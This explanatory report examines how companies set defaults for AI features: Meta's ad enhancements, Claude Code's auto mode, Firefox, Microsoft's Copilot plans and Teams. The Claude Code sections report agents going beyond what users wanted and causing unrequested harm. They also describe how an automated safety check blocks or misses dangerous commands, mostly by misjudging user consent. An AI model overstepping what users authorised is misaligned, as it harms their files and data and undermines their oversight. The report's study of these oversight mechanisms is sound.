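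Opting out can involve several settings. Meta's *Standard Enhancements for Advantage+ Creative* (2025) explains that developers can no longer accept or refuse a bundle of enhancements with one setting. A single-image ad now has four settings. This suits advertisers who want only some of the enhancements, but makes it slower to refuse them all.

### What advertisers report

In summer 2025, the clothing brand Snag Tights noticed AI-generated changes to its ads. Its chief executive said Meta's tools had made them without the brand's knowledge, according to Marketing Brew's *Meta's AI push has made its way into ad creative* (2026). Meta turned off AI testing for the account when the brand asked. In June 2026, the outdoor retailer REI withdrew an ad showing a bicycle with an extra pair of handlebars. REI said Meta had "auto-enrolled" it in the tool that altered the photo, PPC Land reported.

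Other advertisers say that opting out doesn't last. One agency found that AI features came back on when it duplicated ads it had already approved. An executive quoted in EMARKETER's *Meta’s AI ad tools are creating new risks for marketers* said bugs that turned features on had affected most of their 15 clients. In *Agencies disable Meta's AI creative tools* (Gray, 2026), Susan Harangi of the agency Edge Marketing said Meta had applied new enhancements to ads already running.

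These accounts come from people who were willing to complain to reporters, so they can't show how common the problem is. Meta says advertisers can opt out of AI testing at any time in their account settings and are "always in control". A spokesperson told Marketing Brew (*How Meta's AI push is changing ad creation*, 2026) that since March 2026, Meta has saved an advertiser's decision to opt out of creative enhancements and applied it to future campaigns. Harangi complained five months later, but about existing ads, which the change may not cover.

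Opting out once takes little effort, but if Meta doesn't save the decision, an advertiser has to repeat it for every new ad or feature. Users of Internet Explorer 8 likewise had to keep changing its tracking setting. Meta also says that its system may prompt advertisers who apply many manual controls to turn automation back on, because automation gives most of them better results. It says it doesn't penalise those who refuse.

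Some of the automation seems popular. One agency told Marketing Brew that Advantage+ campaigns made up 60–70% of its spending with Meta. Ori Gold of the agency Bench Media told Gray that Meta is very good at choosing which approved ad to show to whom, but not yet reliable enough to decide how an ad should look. Edge Marketing tested an AI-generated background and got five sales from that version and none from the original, but the AI version received twice the spending, and five sales are too few to conclude much from.

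Media buyers, who are unusually attentive users, often keep the automation they find useful and turn off the rest. This supports the view that people change defaults that matter to them. But these buyers have to keep checking what Meta has changed. Gold said that tools meant to reduce production time can shift that time to review. A small business without an agency probably checks less.

### A default that people kept leaving

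A coding agent is an AI system that writes software by editing files and running commands on the user's computer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compared six coding agents and found that, by default, three asked before changing a file in the user's project and three made the change without asking. Anthropic's Claude Code was one of those that asked, and it also asked before running many commands.

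Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, written when Claude Code still asked for permission by default, reported that users approved 93% of requests. By August 2026, the rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic attributes these high rates partly to approval fatigue, in which people who see many requests stop paying close attention to them.

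A 97% approval rate could mean that nearly all the requests were harmless. Anthropic points out that the same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented before starting work. This contrast suggests that they read plans more carefully, but they may instead reject more plans because a plan can be wrong in more ways than a routine command, or because they have changed their minds.

The settings users chose are better evidence of what they thought of the permission requests. In June 2026, about half the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules allowing some commands to run without asking, and nearly all of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests turned off altogether.

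Unlike most defaults, this one took effort to keep, because users had to answer a request every time the agent was about to act. If answering each request takes five seconds and turning them all off takes 30 seconds, a user who sees no value in the requests saves time from the seventh one onwards. Anthropic says developers faced dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day. One developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

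A protective default can therefore fail even when nobody campaigns against it. Banks had to persuade customers to give up overdraft protection, but Claude Code's default gave users a reason to abandon it by requiring their approval every few minutes. Those who abandoned it were less protected than they would have been under a default that required approval less often.

### Claude Code's new default

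On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced that from 14 August, new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in "auto mode". In this mode, a second AI model reviews Claude's actions in place of the user. It is meant to block anything destructive, irreversible or outside the user's own working environment, and everything else goes ahead. After a block, Claude usually looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

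Anthropic notified users who had never set a default and started their new sessions in auto mode. Users who had chosen another default might see a single prompt asking whether they wanted to switch. Nothing changed where a Team administrator had set a default. For the time being, auto mode stayed opt-in for large organisations on the Enterprise plan and for developers who reach Claude through Anthropic's programming interface or a cloud provider.

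Users can easily leave auto mode by pressing Shift+Tab or choosing another mode from a menu, and administrators can disable it for everyone. Anthropic also stopped charging subscribers for the extra computing that the automated check uses, so they pay nothing extra to stay in auto mode.

On 22 October, Anthropic said that the following week auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the same three plans. It promised to email Enterprise administrators before changing the default for their organisations. The change therefore affected people other than programmers, although Anthropic's published data came only from Claude Code.

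Cursor, a rival coding tool, moved more cautiously. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak write that it made a similar automated check the default for new users but left existing users to turn it on themselves. They report that the check blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and that about 7% of conversations using it are interrupted at least once.

None of these figures measures a default effect. Anthropic could estimate one from its staggered rollout by comparing growth in auto mode use among Team users, whose default changed in August, with growth among Enterprise users, whose default didn't. The two groups differ in other ways, but their trends before August would show whether the comparison was reasonable.

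### Whether people notice a dangerous command

To justify the change, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, so approving it did no harm.

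Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out the full results:

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring both the check and the tester to approve each command would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone, so these testers would have added almost nothing as a second safeguard.

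People also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. This fits approval fatigue, although the drop could be partly because the testers who clicked fastest were more likely to reach 50 requests.

Fatigue can't be the main explanation, though, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even near the start. They may have expected every command to be safe, or failed to understand them. If so, asking less often would help only a little.

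Anthropic had an interest in the result, since it sells Claude Code and designed the check. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose if a command deleted files. Developers who could lose a week's work might read more carefully. But people who know they are being evaluated might also take more care than usual. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is so large that the check would probably still do better than a typical user, but the 13.6% is a poor estimate of how often developers miss dangerous commands in their own work.

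Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model graded how much harm each session did and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also leave out unflagged sessions, so they don't measure the risk of an ordinary session.

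The developer Willison (2026) accepted that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but noted that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic was more cautious in its earlier article than in the August announcement. In a test on 52 real cases where Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, the check missed 17%. Anthropic wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action. The new default is therefore much better suited to users who had stopped reading the requests than to the minority who still read them.

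### An independent test with everyday tasks

People did much better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), an experiment with no company funding. In it, 113 Americans who didn't work in software supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of emails, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

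One group of participants approved or refused every action. In a second group, an AI model approved some actions and left the rest to the participant. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| How the assistant got permission | Requests per participant | Unrequested actions blocked | Total time spent |
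|---|---|---|---|
| Participant approved each action | 18.0 | 60% | 142 seconds |
| AI model reviewed actions first | 10.0 | 54% | 120 seconds |
| Participant set rules in advance | 10.9 | 40% | 129 seconds |

The 60% isn't directly comparable with the 13.6% in Anthropic's study. Yan's participants read descriptions in plain language and saw only 18 requests, so they had less chance to tire. The actions were also much milder. In the first group, 88% approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, and some may have wanted the call.

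The AI model flagged all seven unrequested actions but could only refer them to the participants, who approved 46% of them. A check that can only refer actions to people can't protect those who approve them. Claude Code's check can block an action itself, so it can outperform its users, but this also gives it more authority over them.

Participants who wrote rules decided little in advance, because they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Yan's results don't explain why this group approved more than the others, and the groups weren't fully random, because the last people to join all went into the group that set rules. Still, the result counts against the idea that people will take back control if a company lets them write the policy on a settings page.

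### Who decides what the user agreed to

Auto mode replaces thousands of small decisions by users with one set of instructions that Anthropic writes. According to Anthropic's earlier article, users can edit what the check trusts, what it blocks and which exceptions it makes. Anthropic supplies defaults for all three, including more than 20 rules about what to block. Given how people treat other defaults, most users will probably keep these.

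Users can't edit the part that sets how the check interprets what they said. For example, Anthropic's instructions treat "can we fix this?" as a question, which doesn't authorise the agent to change anything. This is a sensible reading, but Anthropic chose it, not the user. When the check missed a dangerous action, it had usually identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Users who approve each action themselves don't have this problem, however carelessly they do it.

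The new default also overrides some earlier choices. While auto mode is on, Claude Code suspends any rule that would let almost any command run unchecked, so the agent may have less freedom than the user gave it. The rule applies again as soon as the user switches modes.

In Aghion and Tirole's terms, users keep formal authority over every action because they can interrupt Claude or leave auto mode. Real authority over individual commands moves to the check. But many users weren't exercising that authority, so the change from asking to acting gave Anthropic less of it than it appears to. For users who had turned off all permission requests, the check adds a safeguard. Someone who read the notice and kept auto mode could fairly say they had delegated these decisions.

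### What developers do as they gain experience

Anthropic's study of Claude Code use, published in February 2026, suggests that experienced users supervise agents differently from new users. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of its turns versus 5% for new users, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

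Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but interruptions aren't a direct measure of oversight. People made about a third of them to correct Claude or give it missing technical information, and 17% because it was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. The people who reach 750 sessions may also have been more relaxed about approvals from the start.

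Two independent surveys asked developers how they handle permission requests. In the study by Salerno and colleagues, published in October 2026, 48% of the 107 people who answered questions about permissions said they read requests carefully. About 21% said they approved requests by default, and 34% said they had become less careful over time. Most (77%) said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges.

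These answers suggest more careful review than Anthropic's testers showed in practice. People may overestimate how carefully they read, and those who volunteer for a survey about permissions may care more about them than other users do. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals can reflect tiredness or a deadline instead of a preference. A company that used past approvals to decide what an agent may do next could therefore give it permanent permission for actions a user approved only because they were tired.

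In a survey of 203 developers, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026) found that 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote still often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely. Among other developers it was 67%, a difference that could be due to chance. Reviewing the finished code isn't a substitute for checking actions, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code.

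Developers who gave agents more freedom also tended to look less closely at the requests they still received. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving coding agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. This gives little support to the idea that warnings would lead developers to review actions more closely, though it doesn't show that awareness causes carelessness.

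### Moving the decision to the end

Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more freedom. In more than half of the answers, developers wanted agents with clear limits, visible actions or changes that could be undone. Zhong and colleagues built a file system with similar safeguards, in which the agent works freely on files but its changes stay provisional until the user accepts them. The user may still have to approve access to sensitive files.

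The researchers tested the system on 11 tasks with hidden side effects. In eight, the agent noticed the damage and undid it. In the other three, the changes remained provisional, so the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as they did without the system and needed less input from the user.

This design restores the protective default that nothing takes effect unless the user agrees, but users mostly give that agreement at the end. If people treat a final review as they treat Claude's plans, they may give it more thought than a stream of small requests. They could also accept a long list of changes without reading it, as many students did when they could accept all of an AI system's suggestions at once. A file system can hold back file changes, but it can't recall an email that an agent has already sent.

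## AI features switched on by default and how users respond

Claude Code users who disliked its permission requests could turn them off for themselves. People who dislike an AI feature can also complain in public, and companies sometimes back down. If complaints regularly changed defaults, users would have more authority than their settings give them, because a company that expected complaints would be more careful about what it switched on by default.

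Changing a setting affects only the person who does it, whereas a successful protest changes the product for everyone, including people who never noticed the feature and people who liked it. Protests can therefore show that users have some collective power over a company, but not that any individual user decided to keep a default.

### Firefox's off switch

Shortly before he became chief executive of Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, Anthony Enzor-DeMeo told interviewers that he wanted to bring AI into Firefox. He said the features would be optional, but there was a backlash anyway. In *Trust is earned. Consent is asked. AI skipped both*, Enzor-DeMeo (2026) recalls that one of his first decisions was to build a switch that turns them all off. He hurried it along partly because of the protests and partly because he too was tired of seeing AI pop up everywhere.

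In the months after Firefox launched a setting for turning off AI, about 1% of users turned AI off completely and 3% turned off particular features. Either 96% or 97% left everything as it was, depending on whether the 3% includes the 1%. People were more likely to turn off features that resembled generative AI, while most found tools such as translation useful.

Someone who thinks users keep the decision could say that the protests had publicised the issue, Mozilla had provided a way to opt out, and hardly anyone wanted it. Someone who thinks the default setter decides could reply that at least 96% of users ended up with exactly what Mozilla had chosen, and that a switch helps only people who look for it. On the delegation view, users left the choice to Mozilla, which was reasonable because they could opt out. Enzor-DeMeo's reading is closest to the delegation view. He doesn't think the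 figures show that people love AI, and concludes that being able to opt out matters most, even if few people do.

The figures can't settle the disagreement because they are keep rates. Mozilla would also need a group of users for whom AI was off by default. About 99% of users left at least some AI on, so the default effect would depend on how many people in the other group turned any of it on (the first column is invented):

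| Share who turn AI on when it starts off | Default effect |
|---|---|
| 95% | 4 points |
| 50% | 49 points |
| 10% | 89 points |

Mozilla's choice would have made little difference in the first row, but in the last it would have settled the outcome for about nine in ten users. Even a large effect would not show whether Mozilla decided for users or users delegated the decision to Mozilla, unless researchers also knew whether users were aware of the features and how much the unwanted ones bothered them.

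The 1% also doesn't measure how many people wanted AI gone, since some may never have thought about turning it off. People with strong objections are more likely to have heard about the switch, so the figure probably reflects strong dislike better than mild dislike. It leaves out anyone who had already moved to another browser. Because the features were optional, people who never used them had little reason to turn them off.

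Surveys of general attitudes toward AI don't measure how users respond to features switched on by default. Enzor-DeMeo cites 2026 Pew Research Center figures showing that about half of US adults use AI chatbots, up from a third two years earlier, and that 59% aren't confident that US companies will develop and use AI responsibly. But someone can use a chatbot every day and still object to AI they didn't ask for in their browser. It would be more useful to ask people about a specific feature that a company had switched on, first whether they knew it was on and then whether they wanted it.

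### Copilot and the hidden cheaper plan

On 31 October 2024, Microsoft added its AI assistant, Copilot, to the Australian Personal and Family plans of Microsoft 365, the home subscription that includes Word, Excel and Outlook. As part of the change, it raised the annual price of the Personal plan from A$109 to A$159 and that of the Family plan from A$139 to A$179, starting from each customer's next renewal.

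Microsoft sent two emails to customers whose subscriptions renewed automatically, and published a blog post. According to *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians*, a statement by Australia's consumer regulator, the ACCC, these messages gave about 2.7 million customers the impression that they had to pay more for Copilot or cancel. But they could also switch to a "Classic" plan, with the same features and price as their old plan and no Copilot. They could find it only by clicking "Cancel subscription" and going on to the next page.

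Suppose a customer values the Office programs at A$300 a year and Copilot at A$10 (both figures are invented). If they pay A$159 for the two, they are A$151 better off than if they cancel, so they stay. The Classic plan, at A$109, would leave them A$191 better off. They are paying A$50 for Copilot, which is worth A$10 to them, and their decision to stay shows only that they didn't want to lose the Office programs. For a similar reason, Romer and Rosenthal's voters accepted a budget they thought was too high. But Microsoft, if the regulator is right, could also hide the alternative most likely to defeat its proposal.

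This is also an unusual variation on Willis's point about controlling the way out, because the option many customers might have preferred appeared only in the cancellation process, where someone who needed Office had no reason to look.

Some customers found the Classic plan anyway. The ACCC says that reports from consumers were critical in alerting it to the plan, and that it also drew on discussions on Reddit and other forums. It took Microsoft to court in late October 2025, alleging that the company had deliberately concealed the plan.

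On 6 November, Microsoft (2025) apologised to Australian subscribers, saying it "could have been clearer" about the cheaper plan with all customers, not just those who tried to cancel. It offered to refund the price difference to anyone who received its email and switched to Classic by the end of the year. Willing (2025), in *Microsoft's Refund Glitch Deepens Customer Trust Challenge Amid Australian Legal Action*, reported that customers had technical problems with the offer.

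The apology gave customers information they should have had a year earlier, but it didn't change the default. Customers would keep paying for Copilot unless they acted before the deadline to get the old plan and a refund. An inattentive customer on the monthly Personal plan would go on paying A$16 instead of A$11.

The ACCC believes that many customers would have chosen Classic if they had known about it. If many switched after the email, that would be some evidence for this view, but if few did, it could mean either that people wanted Copilot or that they hadn't read the email.

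Microsoft is contesting the Australian case and had filed a defence by July 2026, according to *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices?* (2026), a commentary by the Australian law firm Maddocks. The Italian Competition Authority is concerned that Microsoft didn't make it clear enough that the subscription now included AI services. The authority also says Microsoft automatically moved customers to the more expensive plan unless they opted out, according to Reuters' *Italy regulator probes Microsoft over 'Microsoft 365' price hike*. In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened an investigation on 27 July 2026 into whether Microsoft's messages before renewal were misleading. It has made no finding and plans to give an update by the end of the year, according to the CMA's *Microsoft* (2026).

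### Meetings and search boxes

Microsoft has also changed how people turn off AI in Teams, its meeting software. On 6 July 2026, two technology sites reported that meeting organisers could now turn off three AI tools, though only Endicott (2026), in *Teams now lets organizers easily shut down Copilot, Facilitator, and Recap*, specified that they needed a licence. Endicott presented the change as a simplification, while Moore (2026), in *Microsoft makes major Teams AI U-turn following user revolt*, presented it as a victory for angry users.

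By October, organisers and presenters with a Copilot licence could switch the meeting AI on or off during a meeting, which should help when the conversation turns to something sensitive, according to Asböck's *New Meeting AI toggle to control Copilot and Facilitator in Microsoft Teams* (2026). Topedia Blog's *Intelligent Recap in Teams can now stay off* (2026) reported that in November Microsoft separated its meeting recap tool from Copilot, so turning on Copilot no longer had to start a recap.

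The people running a meeting gained better ways to refuse the AI, and could refuse part of it without losing the rest. Participants who don't want AI involved still have no setting of their own and have to ask the organiser to turn it off.

The Windows search box appears to be a clearer reversal. In November 2026, Microsoft said that Copilot would be opt-in when it arrived in the new Windows 11 search, starting in selected markets later in the year. According to Windows Central's *Copilot is coming to Windows 11's new Search UI later this year*, an earlier version called Ask Copilot had no option to turn off the Copilot integration. The article gives Microsoft's promise earlier in 2026 to reduce the amount of Copilot in Windows as the likely reason for the change.

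Ask Copilot was optional and replaced the ordinary search box only for people who wanted it, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft introduces 'Ask Copilot' box to Windows 11's taskbar*. Only a small group of users ever had it, most of them business customers. Microsoft withdrew it from testing in August 2026, saying it wanted to "incorporate your feedback". The company was also merging two Copilot apps at the time, and Windows Central's *Microsoft disables Windows 11's new "Ask Copilot" Taskbar feature* notes that Microsoft didn't explain what the feedback was. Complaints may well have influenced the new design, but the withdrawal didn't reverse a change imposed on every Windows user.

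Companies sometimes remove AI features for reasons other than user objections. In *Microsoft will remove the Copilot shortcut from the Teams chat list*, Endicott (2026) describes the decision as part of an effort to tidy up a fragmented product. The shortcut had led to a stripped-down version of Copilot. Counting every removal as a concession would overstate users' influence.

TechRadar's *Microsoft plans two big interface changes for Windows 11* reports that some users remain cynical about Microsoft's motives despite the new promise, and one version of its headline quotes the prediction that "opt-in always becomes opt-out later". This does happen, though not always. Claude Code's auto mode went from opt-in to on by default in 2026, and another Microsoft product was about to make the same change.

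### When an administrator is the user

From 9 December 2026, Microsoft will turn on Anthropic's Claude models by default for UK organisations that use Copilot. Anthropic works under Microsoft's contracts and oversight but processes the data in the US. Administrators can turn Claude off. If they have not chosen a setting by the deadline, Claude will come on, according to Constantin (2026) in *Claude goes on by default for UK Copilot users from 9 December*.

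The decision to opt out belongs to an administrator rather than to the employees who will use the feature. If an administrator at a company with 5,000 staff misses the notice, the default applies to all 5,000. Counting how many employees "kept" Claude would then not measure their preferences, because they never had a choice. Administrators will also lose a compromise, since Microsoft is retiring a setting that limited Claude to the Microsoft 365 apps.

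Microsoft's default for Claude in Copilot varies by region. Claude was already on for most business customers, but off in the EU, the European Free Trade Association and the UK. It falls outside the EU Data Boundary, Microsoft's commitment to keep European customers' data in the region. The default is changing in the UK because that commitment doesn't cover the UK, according to The Register, which first reported the change. Some of Anthropic's more advanced models stay off by default everywhere because Anthropic keeps data from them, mostly for up to 30 days.

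Organisations in the EU had Claude off by default without having to campaign for it, apparently because of an existing commitment about where their data goes. A rule like this, made in advance, can protect even people who would never have noticed the change.

### Designs that make AI hard to refuse

For *Imposing AI* (2025), Beignon, Thibault and Maudet spent four months in late 2024 collecting examples of AI features in software that hadn't previously had generative AI. The 90 screenshots and descriptions covered 53 interfaces and came from their own use, colleagues, friends, family and social media. They grouped the examples by strategy and compared them with an existing list of deceptive design patterns.

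Researchers found that designers often gave AI the best position on the screen. In the note-taking program Notion, AI took up almost a third of one toolbar. Adobe's Acrobat Reader offered the same assistant in two toolbars, the menu bar, a tooltip and a prompt, and again whenever the user selected text. This makes AI hard to overlook, so inattention isn't always the reason people keep it. But all those buttons are for using the feature rather than turning it off.

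The examples that bear most directly on leaving a default fall into six groups:

| What makes refusing harder | Example from the study |
|---|---|
| There is no lasting off switch | Strava added AI comments to people's workouts with no way to turn them off, and YouTube users could refuse automatic dubbing only one video at a time |
| The usual method doesn't work | Notion users could delete other database fields, but could only "ignore" the AI summary |
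| Refusing is temporary | Apps offered "maybe later" instead of "no" |
| The setting is hard to find | On X, it took five steps to stop the use of personal data for AI training |
| The old way takes longer | Qwant, a search engine, put its web results below a large AI answer |
| Using AI by accident is easy | Pressing the space bar in Notion opened the AI assistant, while other commands needed a slash |

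The first three make refusing impossible, unfamiliar or endless. A hidden setting makes switching harder and makes people less likely to think of it. The last two affect people who have already decided against AI, because they must scroll past it or keep closing it. Someone who stops resisting after the twentieth time may still not want the feature.

Beignon and colleagues also describe a strategy of using language to present AI as magic, with sparkles and purple gradients, or as an assistant with a friendly name. In both cases, companies make vague promises and prepare people for disappointing results, which may seem to call only for another try at the spell or better instructions to the assistant.

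The collection leans towards software the three researchers use, so they don't report how common each design is. They also didn't measure whether the designs changed what people did. They object to AI features mainly because of the environmental impact, which affects what they count as a "bad default". Someone who finds Notion's summaries useful would call the same default a good one. The researchers' examples of refusals that don't last or settings that are hard to find are more persuasive, because those designs are a nuisance whatever people think of AI.

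Unlike an unwanted assistant on the screen, the collection of user data for AI training is invisible to users. Beignon and colleagues found that companies advertised AI features loudly but often hid the training setting among many others, without telling users it existed. A user who finds the setting after a year can stop further use of their data, but changing it won't remove what a model has already learned from that data. User protest is probably least effective at correcting this kind of default.

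### Why companies choose opt-out

Companies usually explain these defaults as a service to users. Microsoft said it had added AI to its Australian home subscriptions "in response to the demand for advanced AI tools", and that the price increase reflected a decade of improvements and would help pay for new ones. It said turning on Claude for business customers affirms its "commitment to offering choice between leading AI models". Google and Anthropic have both pointed to the time users spend reviewing things, as described earlier.

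The argument from demand has some merit. People put off things they want, as the staff at Roshan did when they had to join a savings plan themselves, and some subscribers who would like Copilot would never have added it. But a company could address this by asking everyone once, with no option preselected. Demand can explain why Microsoft offered Copilot to all its customers, but not why the emails left out the plan without it.

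The argument that the new default gives administrators more choice is even weaker. UK administrators could already choose Claude in their settings, so the default changes only what happens if they don't make a choice.

Beignon and colleagues suggest less flattering motives. Companies can use AI features to justify higher subscription prices and to look innovative, and those that have invested huge sums in AI need people to use it. The researchers argue that if demand is weak, a company has to stimulate it. The Australian price rise fits this explanation. However, the researchers inferred these motives from the designs and the state of the market, and they don't claim that designers set out to do harm.

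A company can also profit from letting users opt out of AI features. Enzor-DeMeo writes that while others force AI on people, the most compelling thing Firefox can do is give them a choice. Mozilla is much smaller than Microsoft or Google, and its users can replace Firefox in minutes. Microsoft's home customers have fewer substitutes for Office, as the ACCC points out, so Microsoft risked less by annoying them.

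### Who gets a default changed

Users who quietly change their own settings seem to have little influence on what a company does next. If 1% turn a feature off, the company can take the other 99% as evidence that it chose well. The Firefox switch was a response to public criticism made before anyone could use the switch. In Australia, customers who discovered the Classic plan could save A$40 or A$50 a year, but their discovery helped other people only once the regulator learned of it.

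Sums like these are too small for most people to fight over alone. But if even a tenth of the 2.7 million customers would have chosen Classic, together they were overpaying by at least A$10.8 million a year. The ACCC can act for all of them, and a court can impose a penalty of A$50 million or more for each breach. Microsoft had been telling customers about the price rise for about a year before the ACCC sued, and it apologised within two weeks of the lawsuit.

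Reporters can add pressure too, though its effect is harder to trace. By 22 July 2026, Meta had paused a controversial AI image tool for Instagram, and *Opt in or opt out?* (2026), an item on the US radio show Here & Now, discussed whether such features should be opt-in. The pause removed the tool for everyone, including people who liked it, instead of letting each user choose. Meta still decides whether the tool returns and whether it will be on by default.

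In most of these cases, organised pressure has led companies to make opting out easier or to give users better information. Mozilla added an off switch, and Microsoft told Australians about the cheaper plan. People who did nothing kept the same settings or plan. Windows search came closest to changing from on to off by default, but even there the earlier version was a test that users could decline.

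Complaints that a company ignored are also less likely to make the news, so nobody can work out from these cases how often protest succeeds. A fairer test would take every AI feature that a company switched on in a given year and record which ones drew complaints and which of those the company changed.

The pattern resembles Aghion and Tirole's contingent delegation, since users as a group can sometimes overrule a company after it has acted. But organising a protest or a court case takes far more effort than changing a setting, so a company can do a lot before anyone stops it. It can do the most where people can't see what the default does. An employee in Manchester whose documents start going to a different AI company on 9 December may not know there is anything to complain about.

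## Defaults chosen for each user by machine learning

A personalised default is a setting that a company chooses for a single user by predicting what that user wants. Microsoft's defaults for Claude are not personalised, since they differ between the UK and the EU but everyone in a region starts with the same one. If a company's predictions were always right, users would have much less reason to care who made the decision, because they would get what they wanted either way.

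Personalised defaults are older than today's AI products. *Nudge Your Customers Toward Better Choices* (Goldstein, Johnson and colleagues, 2008) described three kinds. A "smart" default uses facts about the customer; for example, a website might fill in a country code based on the customer's internet address. A "persistent" default repeats an earlier choice, such as an aisle seat. An "adaptive" default responds to what the customer has just chosen, so a buyer who picks a powerful engine might find a sporty steering wheel already selected.

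### How the method works

Suppose an email provider can preset either short or long AI summaries for 100 users. It knows whether each of them mainly reads email on a phone or a computer. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Want short summaries | Want long summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 48 phone users | 44 | 4 |
| 52 computer users | 16 | 36 |

Short summaries are the best single default, but they are wrong for 40 users. To personalise the default, the provider uses the past choices of similar users to estimate how likely each user is to want each option. A phone user has a 92% chance of wanting short summaries, and a computer user has a 69% chance of wanting long ones. The provider presets the more likely option for each person, which is wrong for only 20 users if the estimates are accurate. It then records who keeps the default and uses the results to improve its predictions. A machine-learning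 system can do the same with hundreds of facts about each user instead of just their device.

Some of those 20 users will still be stuck with the wrong default. Suppose a third of users never consider the setting, which is close to the estimate from the search engine experiment, and everyone else switches if the default doesn't suit them. About 13 users are then stuck under the single default and about 7 under the personalised one. Personalising also saves effort, because only 13 people have to change the setting instead of 27.

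Caplin and Martin's "drop-out effect" could erase the first of these gains. If two-thirds of users stopped considering the setting because it was usually right, about 13 of the 20 would be stuck, as many as under the single default. They would be people whose tastes are unusual for their group, such as computer users who like short summaries.

### Learning from defaults that people kept

A real provider doesn't know what its users want. It has records of their settings, which partly reflect its own earlier choices.

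Suppose the provider used to preset short summaries for everyone. Of the 36 computer users who wanted long ones, 24 switched and 12 never considered switching. The records therefore list 28 computer users with short summaries and 24 with long ones. If the system treats a kept default as a preference, it estimates a computer user's chance of wanting long summaries at 46% instead of the correct 69%. It then presets short summaries for both groups, as before, and the 12 users still get short summaries when they want long ones.

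If the provider had started with long summaries for everyone, about 41 of the 52 computer users would have had long summaries and about 29 of the 48 phone users short ones, so the same method would have correctly predicted the more common length in each group. An arbitrary first setting can therefore determine what the system later treats as users' own taste.

If a setting has two options and a third of users keep the default without considering it, any option that more than a quarter of a group wants will look like the majority's choice once the provider presets it.

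Discarding the records of people who kept the default doesn't help. Every computer user who changed the setting switched from short to long, so the system would conclude that all computer users wanted long summaries.

A better remedy is to preset options at random for some users. Goldstein and colleagues give the example of a company that doesn't know whether customers prefer plain or formatted emails. It could send each kind to half of them, with a link for switching, then see how many people switch from each and which browsers they use. In the summaries example, 46% of computer users who started with short summaries would switch, compared with 21% of those who started with long ones. The ratio of these figures matches the true split of 69 to 31, as long as people who want short summaries are as attentive as people who want long ones.

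Random defaults give some people a worse setting than the company could have chosen by predicting what would suit them, so Goldstein and colleagues recommend random defaults only where no option would do harm. One of their examples is the US drug insurance programme that assigned plans at random. The later finding that members with badly fitting plans took fewer of their drugs suggests that the programme didn't meet this condition.

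A company could instead ask a small sample of users to choose, with nothing preselected. Their choices give direct evidence of what they want, but they may know little about the alternatives, like the Google users who had never tried Bing. In *Personalizing Default Rules and Disclosure with Big Data*, Porat and Strahilevitz (2014) proposed a more thorough version for legal defaults, such as contract terms. A small part of the population, whom they call "guinea pigs", would get detailed information and plenty of time to decide. Everyone else would start with the choices of the guinea pigs who most resembled them in personality, circumstances and behaviour.

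Companies already use random assignment to personalise their offers. In *Design and Evaluation of Personalized Free Trials* (2020), Yoganarasimhan, Barzegary and Pani used data from a software firm that had randomly given new users a free trial of 7, 14 or 30 days. They built seven systems for choosing each user's trial length and estimated how well each system would have performed.

To do this, they looked at users who happened to get the trial length that a system would have chosen, and gave more weight to those who were less likely to get it. If each length had a one-in-three chance, for example, each matching user would count as three. The best system used lasso, a fairly simple statistical method that ignores facts that add little to the prediction. The firm sets the trial length, so it isn't quite a default, but the same test would work for a setting that users can change.

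### When the system aims at revenue

A company can use machine learning to predict both what users want and what they will tolerate. *Learning to Match* (2018), an account of machine learning at the travel site Booking.com, explains how records of past experiments can help predict which settings will make a user most likely to behave in a certain way. A company can use this method either to satisfy customers or to make extra sales.

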